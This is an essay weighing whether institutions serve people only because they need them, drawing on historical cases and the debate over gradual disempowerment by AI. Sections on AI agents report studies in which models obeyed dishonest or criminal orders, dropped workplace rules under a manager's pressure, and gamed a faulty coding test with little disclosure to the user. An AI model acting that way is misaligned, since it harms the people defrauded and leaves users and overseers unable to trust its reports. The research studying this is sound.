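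These studies measure how people are governed, which can differ sharply from how well they live. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care and schooling, although the state doesn't need their taxes and foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, do most of the country's work. Until 2020 most of these foreigners needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and many worked in dangerous heat for low pay. The people whose labour Qatar needs most have therefore fared worse than its citizens, whose labour it needs less. Qatar's rulers do need the citizens' loyalty, which may explain the generous benefits. Foreign workers have had little power to bargain, because employers could replace them from abroad and they could not easily change jobs.

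### How high the floor is

Defenders of the dependence view can accept most of this by falling back on Duvenaud's weaker claim that needing people sets only a minimum standard for how institutions treat them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they argue that systems "eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs". On this view, it is unsurprising that serfs were poor or that schools taught obedience.

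The minimum a serf received was close to bare survival. In Domar's account, the landowner takes all or most of what his peasants produce beyond that, restrained only by custom and the risk that they will run away. Russian serfs lived like this for about two centuries, until the Tsar freed them in 1861. Their number grew, so the minimum did keep them alive as a class, but it didn't rise as the country became richer.

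Institutions that need workers have less reason to keep them alive when they are cheap to replace. Slave traders landed roughly 400,000 Africans in what became the United States, where nearly four million people were enslaved by 1860. They landed more than two million in the British Caribbean, where fewer than 700,000 people were still enslaved when abolition took effect in 1834. Some of the Caribbean captives had been sold on to other colonies and a few had gained their freedom, but the main reason for the difference is that deaths outnumbered births on the sugar islands. While ships kept bringing new captives, a planter could work people to death and keep up his workforce by buying others. After Britain banned the trade in 1807, many planters began to encourage births because they could no longer replace the dead so easily.

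In China the floor gave more protection to people who could work than to those who couldn't. The state meant to leave peasants enough food to be productive, and working-age adults were more likely to survive than old people and young children. City workers did better still. When the government finally cut their rations, it usually kept the rations above subsistence, while peasants starved.

The floor also took a long time to have an effect. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders that a famine was possible, but the state didn't reduce its demands that autumn. Meng and colleagues report that the government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. It then sent recently recruited factory workers back to their villages to restore the weakened workforce and limit further falls in production. In 1961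 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and used up 30 million tons of reserves, which it had built up partly as insurance against disaster.

The response shows that the government's dependence on harvests eventually mattered. A government that didn't need harvests would have had less reason to restore the rural workforce, although it would also have had less reason to take so much grain. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China has had no famine since.

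The Communist Party survived China's famine and still governs the country. The Soviet government lasted another 58 years after the famine of 1932–33, which killed up to 6.5 million people, and North Korea's ruling family kept power through the famine of the 1990s. All three governments needed their farmers, but they could lose millions of them and stay in power.

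## What people gain when they get the vote

The Chinese peasants who starved after 1959 couldn't vote their government out. Comparing democracies with dictatorships is a poor way to find out how much a vote would have helped them, because democracies also tend to be richer and to have had better schools and courts for longer. Any of these differences could explain why fewer children die in democracies. Better evidence comes from cases where a group gained the vote, or a practical way to use it, while much else stayed the same.

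Such cases also help separate the effect of the vote (the explicit channel) from the effect of being needed for work (the implicit one). Households and employers depended on American women's work, and southern landowners depended on Black labour, as much in the year before each group could vote as in the year after. If governments treated these groups better afterwards, their usefulness alone can't explain the change.

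### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American states gave women the vote at different times from 1869 onwards, and a constitutional amendment extended it to the rest of the country in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) used these dates to test whether women's votes affected public spending and child deaths. If they did, both should have departed from their earlier trends in each state when its women got the vote.

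Legislators immediately began to vote differently, and local spending on public health rose suddenly. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Scientists had recently learned that bacteria cause many diseases, and the new money paid for campaigners to teach household hygiene door to door. Deaths fell only from the infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent, whereas rising incomes would probably have reduced other deaths too.

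The main weakness of Miller's evidence is that most states chose when to enfranchise women. A strong reform movement might have won both the vote and government support for hygiene campaigns, which women had previously led through charities. For this to explain Miller's results, reformers would have had to win both at about the same time in one state after another. That is possible, but less likely than governments responding to the new voters.

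Some of the gains women made after winning the vote were later reversed (Morgan-Collins 2018). In 1921, for example, Congress began to fund health care for mothers and infants, but it let the programme lapse in 1929. A common explanation is that politicians had expected women to vote as a bloc and lost interest when they didn't.

Some of the benefits reached people who still couldn't vote. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav found in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* that children who grew up after suffrage stayed in school longer, especially Black children and southern white children. Most Black children lived in southern states that kept their mothers from voting, so white women's votes may have helped secure funding for their schooling. But the extra schooling raised later earnings only for other groups, not for Black southerners.

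### Ballots that more people could use

In the 1990s Brazil already had universal suffrage and compulsory voting, but many votes didn't count. To choose a state legislator, a voter had to write the candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its state legislature in 1998, and 23% of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note. About a quarter of the votes in these contests were blank or invalid.

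The electoral authority then introduced voting machines, mainly to count votes faster. The voter types a number on a keypad like a telephone's, and the machine shows the candidate's photograph or warns that the number is wrong. The chief designer called the fall in invalid votes a surprise. The case is a better test than women's suffrage in one respect, because the machines didn't come from a political movement to help the poor.

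In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. The share of valid votes was about 12 percentage points higher just above it, and the difference was larger where more people were illiterate. There was no jump at the cutoff in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Turnout was the same on both sides, so the machines mostly helped people who already went to the polls cast valid votes.

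The effect on policy is harder to measure, because each state has one budget for all its municipalities. Fujiwara used the fact that states with many voters in large municipalities switched mostly in 1998, while the others switched mostly in 2002. He estimated that a complete switch raised the share of a state's budget that went to health care by 3.4 percentage points. Two invented states show the pattern this would produce:

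| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in large municipalities | 80% | 20% |
| Rise in health share after the 1998 election | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Rise in health share after the 2002 election | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

Health spending should grow faster in State A at first and then faster in State B. Few other causes would favour one kind of state for four years and the other kind for the next four. Real state budgets followed this pattern, but health spending by municipal governments, which voters elect in different years, did not.

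The 3.4-point increase was equal to about a third of what states had been spending on health, and it took about eight years. Total spending didn't clearly change, so the money came from elsewhere in the budget, apparently from administration. Among mothers who hadn't finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 points from an average of 36%, though this estimate is imprecise. The share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by about half a point from 7.7%. There was no clear change among more educated mothers, who are more likely to use private doctors.

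Fujiwara had only 27 states to compare, and he warned that worse services elsewhere might have offset some of the gains in health. A drop in fraud could also explain the gains. *Free or fair elections* reports that the machines also prevented officials from adding votes to the tally sheets after the polls had closed. Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explained his results. If it did play a part, some of the benefit came from honest counting rather than easier voting, but either way politicians had to win more real votes.

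### After the literacy tests

Many southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the electoral register. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed the tests in seven of the eleven southern states. The National Bureau of Economic Research (2012) reports that Black registration was below 8% in Mississippi just before the Act and above 50% in every southern state by 1967.

In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) studied state funding to counties. They tested whether counties with many Black residents gained more after 1965, relative to other counties, in southern states that lost their literacy tests than in southern states that had never used them. They made this comparison because heavily Black counties might have gained for other reasons, such as new anti-poverty programmes, which should have helped similar counties in both groups of states.

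Over 20 years, turnout and state transfers to counties rose roughly in proportion to each other. A county where turnout rose from 40% to 50%, an increase of a quarter, could expect about a quarter more money from the state.

However, the Act also put the states that had used the tests under closer federal supervision, so their politicians may have been responding partly to Washington. The study also measures money going to counties, not to people. White officials still ran most of these counties and could spend the extra money mainly on white residents. The results are good evidence that state politicians began to compete for Black votes, but weaker evidence of how much Black families received.

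### Elections in Africa

Many African countries moved from dictatorship to competitive elections in the 1990s. National statistics don't reliably show the effect on infant deaths, because the women who have children after such a change may be better educated than those who had them before. Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa*, avoided this problem by comparing babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation, using surveys from 28 countries in which women listed all their births.

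Kudamatsu found that infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 10%, in African countries that democratized. According to an extract on the blog DemocracySpot, it didn't fall where a dictator held multiparty elections and won them, with a couple of exceptions. Voting evidently did little for people who couldn't remove their ruler. But the countries where dictators lost may have differed in other ways too. Kudamatsu accounted for income, war and foreign aid, but he couldn't account for everything that changed in Africa when the Cold War ended.

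*Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024), a wider comparison of 61 transitions to democracy, reports no effect on child mortality on average. Child deaths fell faster than expected in 21 countries and more slowly in 8, with no measurable change in the other 32. Most of the large gains were in sub-Saharan Africa and formerly communist countries, which is consistent with Kudamatsu's result. Madagascar had 29% fewer child deaths than the researchers would have expected under authoritarian rule, while Chile had almost 50% more.

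These percentages depend on an estimate of what would have happened without democracy. Chile's military government had cut child deaths very quickly, and the estimate presumably assumes it would have kept doing so. But the 8 countries can't all be dismissed as estimation errors. Dictatorships sometimes protect children well for reasons of their own, and elected governments don't always do better.

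### Compulsory voting in Austria

Austria's nine states have at different times made voting compulsory and then dropped the requirement. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) compares the states in elections from 1949 to 2010. Turnout rose from roughly 80% to 90% when voting was compulsory, although the authorities almost never fined anyone for not voting.

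State spending didn't clearly change, either in total or in how governments divided it between welfare, infrastructure and administration. Total spending rose by an estimated 3% or so, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.9% to a rise of 7.1%. A modest effect is possible, but not one close to the increase of about a third in health spending that followed the voting machines in Brazil and women's suffrage in the US. The parties' vote shares didn't change noticeably either.

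Surveys suggest why. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 15 percentage points among people who preferred no party, but by only 3 or 4 points among supporters of the main parties. It also raised turnout more among people who had little interest in politics and didn't read newspapers regularly. Hoffman and colleagues think these people, on average, voted much like everyone else. Their votes may also have depended little on what governments did, which would give politicians little reason to try to win them over.

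An effect is fairly hard to detect in Austrian states because the federal government collects over 95% of taxes, and about half of what it passes to the states is for fixed purposes. Still, the states controlled enough money to make quite different choices. Lower Austria spent 40% of its budget on infrastructure between 1980 and 2012, while neighbouring Burgenland spent 13%.

Higher turnout sometimes changes policy. Hoffman and colleagues discuss a study of Switzerland in which postal voting brought more people to the polls, but the added voters knew less about politics, and welfare spending fell by 4–7%. They couldn't fully explain why this result differed from their own. Another Swiss study they cite found that compulsory voting increased support for left-wing positions in referendums. In Australia, where working-class people had voted much less than the wealthy before compulsory voting,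 Anthony Fowler's 2013 study found that it raised the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 percentage points.

### Who the new voters are

The difference between Austria and Brazil seems to lie in who cast the extra votes, since the number was about the same. Compulsory voting added about 10 votes for every 100 registered Austrians, and Brazil's voting machines added about 12 valid votes for every 100 people who went to the polls. The added Brazilian voters were mostly poor, relied on public clinics and had been trying to vote. The added Austrian voters had previously chosen not to.

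In a simple model of elections, two parties compete and both end up offering what the voter in the middle wants. Suppose nine voters want the state to spend 4%, 5%, 6% and so on up to 12% of its budget on clinics, so the middle voter wants 8%. If two more people vote, one wanting 6% and the other 10%, the middle stays at 8%. But if both newcomers want 15%, the middle moves to 9%. The newcomers change policy only in the second case, because both of them want more spending than the original middle voter.

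The gains from voting should therefore be large when a group with distinct needs was shut out, and small when the new voters resemble the old ones. Most of the cases fit. American women placed more weight than men on children's health, and Black southerners had been getting less from their states than white residents wanted for themselves. The Australian result fits too, although the workers who stayed at home already had the right to vote. So the gains depend on whether politicians already need a group's votes, not on whether the group has the legal right to vote.

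This explanation is plausible, but researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it rests on a few cases. Journals also tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so extensions of the vote that had an effect may be overrepresented. A stronger test would be to predict, before looking at the budgets, which groups differ most from existing voters and what they want.

These studies also can't show what votes would achieve in a state that didn't need its people, because every government in them depended on its citizens' work and taxes. That dependence may be part of why votes influence governments.

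### Drifting after the gain

Studies of whether policy follows public opinion mostly cover people who can already vote, and they often find that governments respond more to the rich. Gilens's data on American policy begin in 1981, sixteen years after the Voting Rights Act, and record whether politicians adopted new proposals, not whether they kept the schools and clinics that earlier voters had won. A group can therefore have little success with new proposals and still benefit from what it gained when politicians first had to compete for its votes.

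Suppose the imaginary health service treats 30 in every 100 patients from a group that can't vote. After the group gets the vote, the service treats 60, but over the next twenty years the figure slips to 50 as managers and politicians pursue other aims. The group has good reason to complain about the drop, but if the service went back to treating it as it did before the group could vote, another 20 in every 100 patients would go untreated.

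## Human staff as a source of failure and of restraint

The literacy tests that kept Black southerners off the electoral register depended on the judgement of local officials. A county registrar usually chose the passage of law that an applicant had to explain and decided whether the explanation was good enough, so he could fail a Black applicant who had given a better answer than a white one he passed. Staff can also use their discretion to refuse a harmful order or to carry it out less harshly.

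### One act, two verdicts

Suppose a minister orders benefit offices to stop the payments of anyone who misses an appointment. One clerk learns that a claimant missed hers because her son was in hospital, and quietly records that she came. Another clerk never stops anyone's payments because he spends his afternoons on the phone to friends. Both clerks are sources of agency loss to the minister, as they would be in the model of the landlord and his tenant. But the first clerk's disobedience protects the mother, and the second clerk's laziness would also have kept her payments going.

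*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) quotes Max Weber's view that a good official should carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". The democratic argument for this is that voters can't steer a state whose officials follow only the laws they like. The paper points out that officials are also moral agents, whom we hold responsible for what they do. People usually want officials to obey good orders and resist terrible ones, and the same staff have to do both.

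How much the second part is worth depends on how often staff resist and whether it changes what happens to anyone.

### The men who could step out

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, studies a case in which refusing was unusually easy. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg whom Germany sent to occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, outside the village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to send the Jewish men of working age to a camp and to shoot the women, children and old people. Visibly distressed, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

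About a dozen men stepped out. Others asked for different duties after the shooting began, or slipped away. Browning estimates that this second group made up 10 to 20% of the men in the firing squads, so at least 80% carried on until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

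Fear of punishment explains little of why the men killed. Those who stepped out faced insults and unpleasant duties, but Browning notes that no defence lawyer in the post-war trials could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to severe punishment. He thinks conformity mattered most, because a man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same court records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), gave far more weight to antisemitism. The records come mostly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so the true share of refusers may be lower than they suggest.

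The policemen's reluctance affected how the killing was organised. In later operations the battalion more often cleared ghettos and loaded trains, while auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting. This made the work easier for the policemen but did not help the victims.

### The colonel who was looking for maps

Refusal had a much larger effect in the Philippines in February 1986. President Ferdinand Marcos had claimed victory in an election that most observers thought he had stolen. Part of the army mutinied, and huge crowds gathered around the rebels' camps in Manila to protect them. On the morning of 24 February, General Josephus Ramas ordered a marine commander, Colonel Braulio Balbas, to fire on Camp Crame, the rebels' headquarters. Balbas had howitzers and mortars within range, but he answered that he was still looking for maps. When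 the general repeated the order, Balbas said that he was still positioning the guns, and he never fired. A helicopter unit sent to attack the camp landed there instead and joined the rebels, and Marcos fled the country the next day.

Balbas relied on hidden information, which economists usually treat as a problem. The general couldn't see whether his colonel had a map. Balbas doesn't deserve all the credit, because the crowds made the order much harder to obey, the United States was abandoning Marcos, and officers find it easier to disobey a president who looks likely to fall. But if the marines had fired into a camp surrounded by civilians, many people would have died whoever ended up in power.

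Trapp could do without the dozen men who stepped out because hundreds remained, but Ramas needed the particular people who had the guns, and several units did not carry out his orders on the same morning.

### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

Researchers can study how AI agents respond to bad orders more easily than how soldiers do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In most of them, a player saw a die roll and reported the number, earning one cent for reporting a one and six cents for reporting a six, so players could earn more by lying.

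In the first experiments, people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give the program exact rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People evidently cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating, even to a machine.

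Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. The writers didn't ask for significantly more cheating from AI agents than from human ones, but the agents responded very differently to requests to cheat as much as possible. In this die game and in a second game about declaring income for tax, human agents fully complied with roughly 25 to 40% of such requests, although they earned more by complying. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied with about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

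Warnings helped only partly. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the other three models mostly kept complying with requests to cheat in the die game. The only warning that worked on all four was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Whoever runs the system would have to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it by name, and a user who wants to cheat is very unlikely to add the ban.

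These experiments are limited because the human agents were anonymous Americans on a recruitment website who lost a few cents by refusing, while an employee may lose her job. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, defends the tasks on the grounds that behaviour in the tax game predicts real tax compliance. That is better evidence that the game tests honesty than that it tests willingness to stand up to a superior. The policemen at Józefów, who faced comrades, refused much less often than people who played for cents. The gap between people and machines may therefore be smaller in a real office.

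The person giving the order can also choose whom to ask. In another of the experiments, people who could choose their agent preferred those with a record of dishonesty, whether human or machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman and others in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick the agents who gave away the least.

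To see how this choice affects refusal, suppose five agents are available and each decides independently whether to obey a bad order, with people complying 40% of the time and AI agents 95%.

| Chance that the order succeeds | Five people | Five AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| One willing agent is enough | 92% | Almost 100% |
| All five must cooperate | 1% | 77% |

When an order needs only one willing agent out of five, human refusal hardly protects anyone. If each person has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one complies is still about 92%. Replacing people with machines therefore makes little difference to these orders, but it makes a large difference to orders that need everybody. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't. At Józefów they followed one another into compliance, and in Manila one unit's defection encouraged the next. Copies of a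 single AI model probably decide even more alike, which would bring the 77% chance that all five comply closer to the 95% chance that any one copy does.

### Newer models

Later tests of AI obedience gave more mixed results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models instructed to protect a company's profits in a scenario where this meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven did so systematically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98% of the requests to lie about dice, so a model that obeys a petty dishonest order may still refuse a grave one, and the same is probably true of people.

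Pressure from a superior can also lead AI agents to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave twelve models a regulation to follow at work. Most obeyed every time when the text said what the rule "requires" and nothing conflicted with it, but an agent would drop the rule when a manager with a tight budget asked it to save money. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model had mentioned the rule in its written reasoning. An inspector who could read that reasoning would know more about these violations than General Ramas knew about the maps. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), AI agents in a low-status role were more likely to fulfil unsafe requests than agents in a high-status role, much as people are.

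Developers can evidently train models to refuse some orders, and models differ greatly in this. When people staff an institution, the limits on what it can order depend on thousands of individual consciences, most of them weak. Every copy of a model gets the same training, so with AI staff those limits would depend on a few decisions by the company that trains the model and the organisation that deploys it. Those decisions could set much firmer limits than there were at Józefów, or no limits.

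### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, shows what can happen when an agency no longer needs its staff to look at each case. The welfare office had long compared the earnings people reported with tax office records. If the two didn't match, an officer looked into it and could ask the employer for pay records. The government automated this work from 2015, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

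The software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The software counted A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculated that she owed money. People in her position then had to prove that they didn't, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

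Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that the law didn't allow welfare debts based on averaged income. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

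In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023 a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for money. It also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison denies this.

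Robodebt reflects badly on human officials, since people designed it, held back the legal advice and ignored the warnings. The old system had protected people through a fairly ordinary check. An officer who asked for the payslips would have seen that the woman had no job from January and closed the case, without having to defy anyone. Better software could have made the same check. But once the software didn't need an officer's judgement, an officer who objected could not stop the letters from going out.

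### Whether faithful machines would serve people better

AI might do better than officials who stay home, overpay for paper and shoot when told to. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of AI, made this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes he posted on the forum LessWrong. "Humans are very flawed!" he wrote. "Selfish, close-minded, incompetent." He argued that AI aligned with people could do better in every respect and might even increase people's control over their situation. He therefore thought that keeping decisions in human hands could be a grave mistake.

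Davidson also doubted the hypothesis. In his view, the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than nobody. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earned. Because they would have the money, they would also decide which culture sold. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe with misaligned AI.

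Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that everything depends on whom the AI is aligned to. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. In his view, the person at the top often serves the organisation more than they control it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The office still bears the king's title, but the king now has almost no say in what it does.

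Kulveit then posed a dilemma about AI in government. If the AI systems serve the American state as a whole, no human has real power over them and politicians merely sign what the systems produce. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson asked why office-holders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why the systems, if they did serve the state, wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and their successors gave up the rest of their power partly because they remembered this.

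Another weakness of the tax office example is that the king's power over taxes passed to Parliament and ministers, who are also people. The history shows that the head of an institution can become a figurehead, but not that an institution can escape the control of everyone who works in it. It also doesn't establish whether an institution without human staff could escape human control.

Kulveit's question of whom the AI serves is still the right one to ask about Davidson's argument on flawed humans. Robodebt's software did what the department running it intended, and more capable software with the same aim would have sent the same demands with fewer address errors.

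Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about money. Kulveit pointed out that income from shares or taxes depends on a state that enforces property rights and hands out the proceeds, so people would rely on the state more heavily. Davidson answered that they already rely on it completely. A colleague who replied for Kulveit said that someone who loses her savings but can still work doesn't starve, while a pensioner who loses his pension might. This is a good answer because it identifies what people would lose even if their average income rose. On culture, Kulveit argued that what people read and watch shapes what they want, so customers can't be relied on to keep culture in check. Davidson thought people would still own the machines that made it.

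The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would happen to most people. Davidson accepts that states may lose their reason to put citizens first once they don't need citizens' labour, and that power may then pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts only that those few would lose power too, a question that matters much less to everyone else.

### An AI representative for everyone

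If institutions have capable AI agents, individuals could have them too. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing AI delegates that can argue for people's interests, which could reduce agency loss in several of the cases above. No resident of the city that overpaid for its road had reason to hire an investigator by herself. If an AI representative could investigate for $5, half of what each resident had lost, it would be worth paying for alone, and Olson's problem would disappear. A representative could also fill in the form for a pensioner who is missing out on Pension Credit, or tell someone with a Robodebt letter that averaging doesn't prove they owe a debt.

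Kulveit thinks that personal AI representatives would help people only somewhat. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he argues that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. People can already hire only worse lawyers than a large company can, but he expects the gap to grow. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever opponent has to outwit only the best person inside. A citizen with a cheap model would face a company running a far stronger one at full power. The company's agents could also share information and act together, while millions of personal agents with different aims would struggle to agree. He concludes that people would still need a state committed to empowering them.

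In a dispute over a road contract, a resident will spend at most $10 on computing, while the contractor could spend millions and still profit. If the contract is plainly corrupt, a cheap model may be enough for the resident, but if the outcome depends on who argues better, the contractor will usually win.

Some replies to Kulveit tried to repair the idea. One proposed that the government run the system and give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that the representatives debate under fixed rules in something like a parliament as large as the population. This would deal with unequal computing power, but people would depend on the state to keep the system fair, and the state is one of the institutions the representatives are supposed to watch. Another reply argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. That may be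 true among people who already agree, such as the students who wanted TikTok switched off for everyone, but it would help less among taxpayers who disagree about what to cut.

A representative is also an agent, and its user often can't check its work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave AI models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 19 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. When asked what they would do in similar dilemmas, all three models rejected the shortcut every time. Asking a representative whether it is honest would therefore be a poor way to choose one. A user who can't read code would learn the difference only from someone who had tested the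 models.

### Whose loss would fall

AI staff would probably reduce agency loss a good deal for the people in charge of an institution. They don't skip work, and they carry out more of their principal's requests, including dishonest ones. If Kulveit is right about institutions and their nominal heads, some of this gain would serve the organisation's own aims instead of any person's, but today's ministers and chief executives would probably get most of it at first.

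Whether automation helps the people an institution serves depends on why it now serves them badly. Indian pupils whose teacher is absent suffer because nobody carries out a good instruction, and an AI tutor could help them if it taught well. Australians with false debts suffered because the instruction itself was bad, and more obedient staff would not have helped them. Staff discretion protects people a little against many orders and a great deal against a few, mainly those that need many people to cooperate at once, such as firing on a crowd or running a ministry after a coup. An institution could automate its teaching and paperwork and still keep people in the posts that carry out those few orders.

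Personal representatives would reduce the loss most where an institution owes someone something definite and nobody has much reason to contest it, as with an unclaimed pension. Where a stronger party wants the opposite outcome, representatives would help people who now have no help, but those people could still fall further behind the stronger party.

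## Whether the premise overstates how well institutions serve people

Parties, public agencies, governments and firms often serve people worse than they could, even when people hold every post. The claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with people can mean three things, and these failures are direct evidence against only one of them.

### Three meanings of "fairly aligned"

The phrase can mean that institutions serve people well. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this meaning when they write that societal systems broadly produce outcomes people prefer, and when they cite the ease of buying coffee to show that the economy works for consumers. They add in a footnote that monopolies and harm to outsiders complicate this claim, including in the coffee trade.

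The premise can also mean that institutions serve people better than they would if they needed nobody. Most of the argument about states depends only on this comparison. Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions stay "at least somewhat tethered" to human needs because people make, interpret and enforce the laws. Their example of oil states compares governments that need taxpayers with governments that don't. In this sense, the premise could be true even of a dreadful government, as long as it would be worse if it didn't need people.

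Or the premise can mean only that there is a limit to how bad life can get for people whom institutions need. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this limit when they write that regimes eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic needs, and that a harmful custom can do only limited damage because it needs living followers. Duvenaud described the same limit when he told 80,000 Hours that life "can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper's most alarming forecast, that people may become unable to secure their own survival, describes what could happen once that limit is gone.

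| Meaning | Where the argument needs it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people well | The coffee example and the proposed remedies | Large shortfalls in institutions that people run |
| They serve people better than if they needed nobody | The argument about states and the forecast of further drift | Evidence that law, wealth or something else would protect people anyway |
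| There is a floor | The limits on past regimes and customs, and the forecast about survival | Regimes that let huge numbers of people die and stayed in power |

Kulveit and colleagues qualify their premise in a footnote, where they claim only "some degree of alignment", which fits the comparison and the floor. Showing that institutions serve people badly would therefore refute the wording of the main text but not the footnote.

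Kulveit and colleagues also make the comparison in a stronger and a weaker form. In their summary, they write that alignment has been stable "only" because institutions need people. In the chapter on states, they write that human involvement creates "the majority" of it. If alignment depends only on institutions needing people, almost none of it might remain once that need ends. If the need provides the majority, nearly half might remain. Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurement to settle which is right, and they acknowledge that many systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment.

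### An imaginary scale

Institutions could be given an imaginary score from 0, meaning that they let people die, to 100, meaning that they do everything for people that today's resources allow. A trusting reader might take "fairly aligned" at face value and give today's institutions 70. A sceptic who has read about absent health workers and unclaimed pensions might give them 40.

Suppose a reader who trusts institutions and a sceptic both think institutions would serve people at a level of 10 if AI did all the work and institutions needed nobody. The trusting reader then expects a fall from 70 to 10, and the sceptic expects a fall from 40 to 10. If institutions that depend on people collapse when they treat them worse than 20, both readers expect people to fall well below the minimum that has protected them so far.

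The end point is the same only because the two readers agreed on it in advance. They might instead agree on how much being needed is worth:

| What the two readers agree on | End point if today's score is 70 | End point if today's score is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| People end up at 10 wherever they start | 10 | 10 |
| Being needed is worth 30 points | 40 | 10 |
| Being needed accounts for three-quarters of the score | 17.5 | 10 |

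In this table, lowering today's score from 70 to 40 makes the end point worse in two of the three cases and leaves it unchanged in the third. A low score today is reassuring only if it is evidence that being needed does little for people and that most of what they get depends on something else.

Law, competition between institutions, norms such as pity and professional pride, and wealth could all keep institutions serving people whom nobody needs. Suppose they account for 5, 4, 3 and 3 of the sceptic's 40 points. People whom nobody needed would then end up at 25 instead of 10, above the old floor. Being needed would account for only 15 of the 40 points, so it would be wrong to credit it with most of the alignment.

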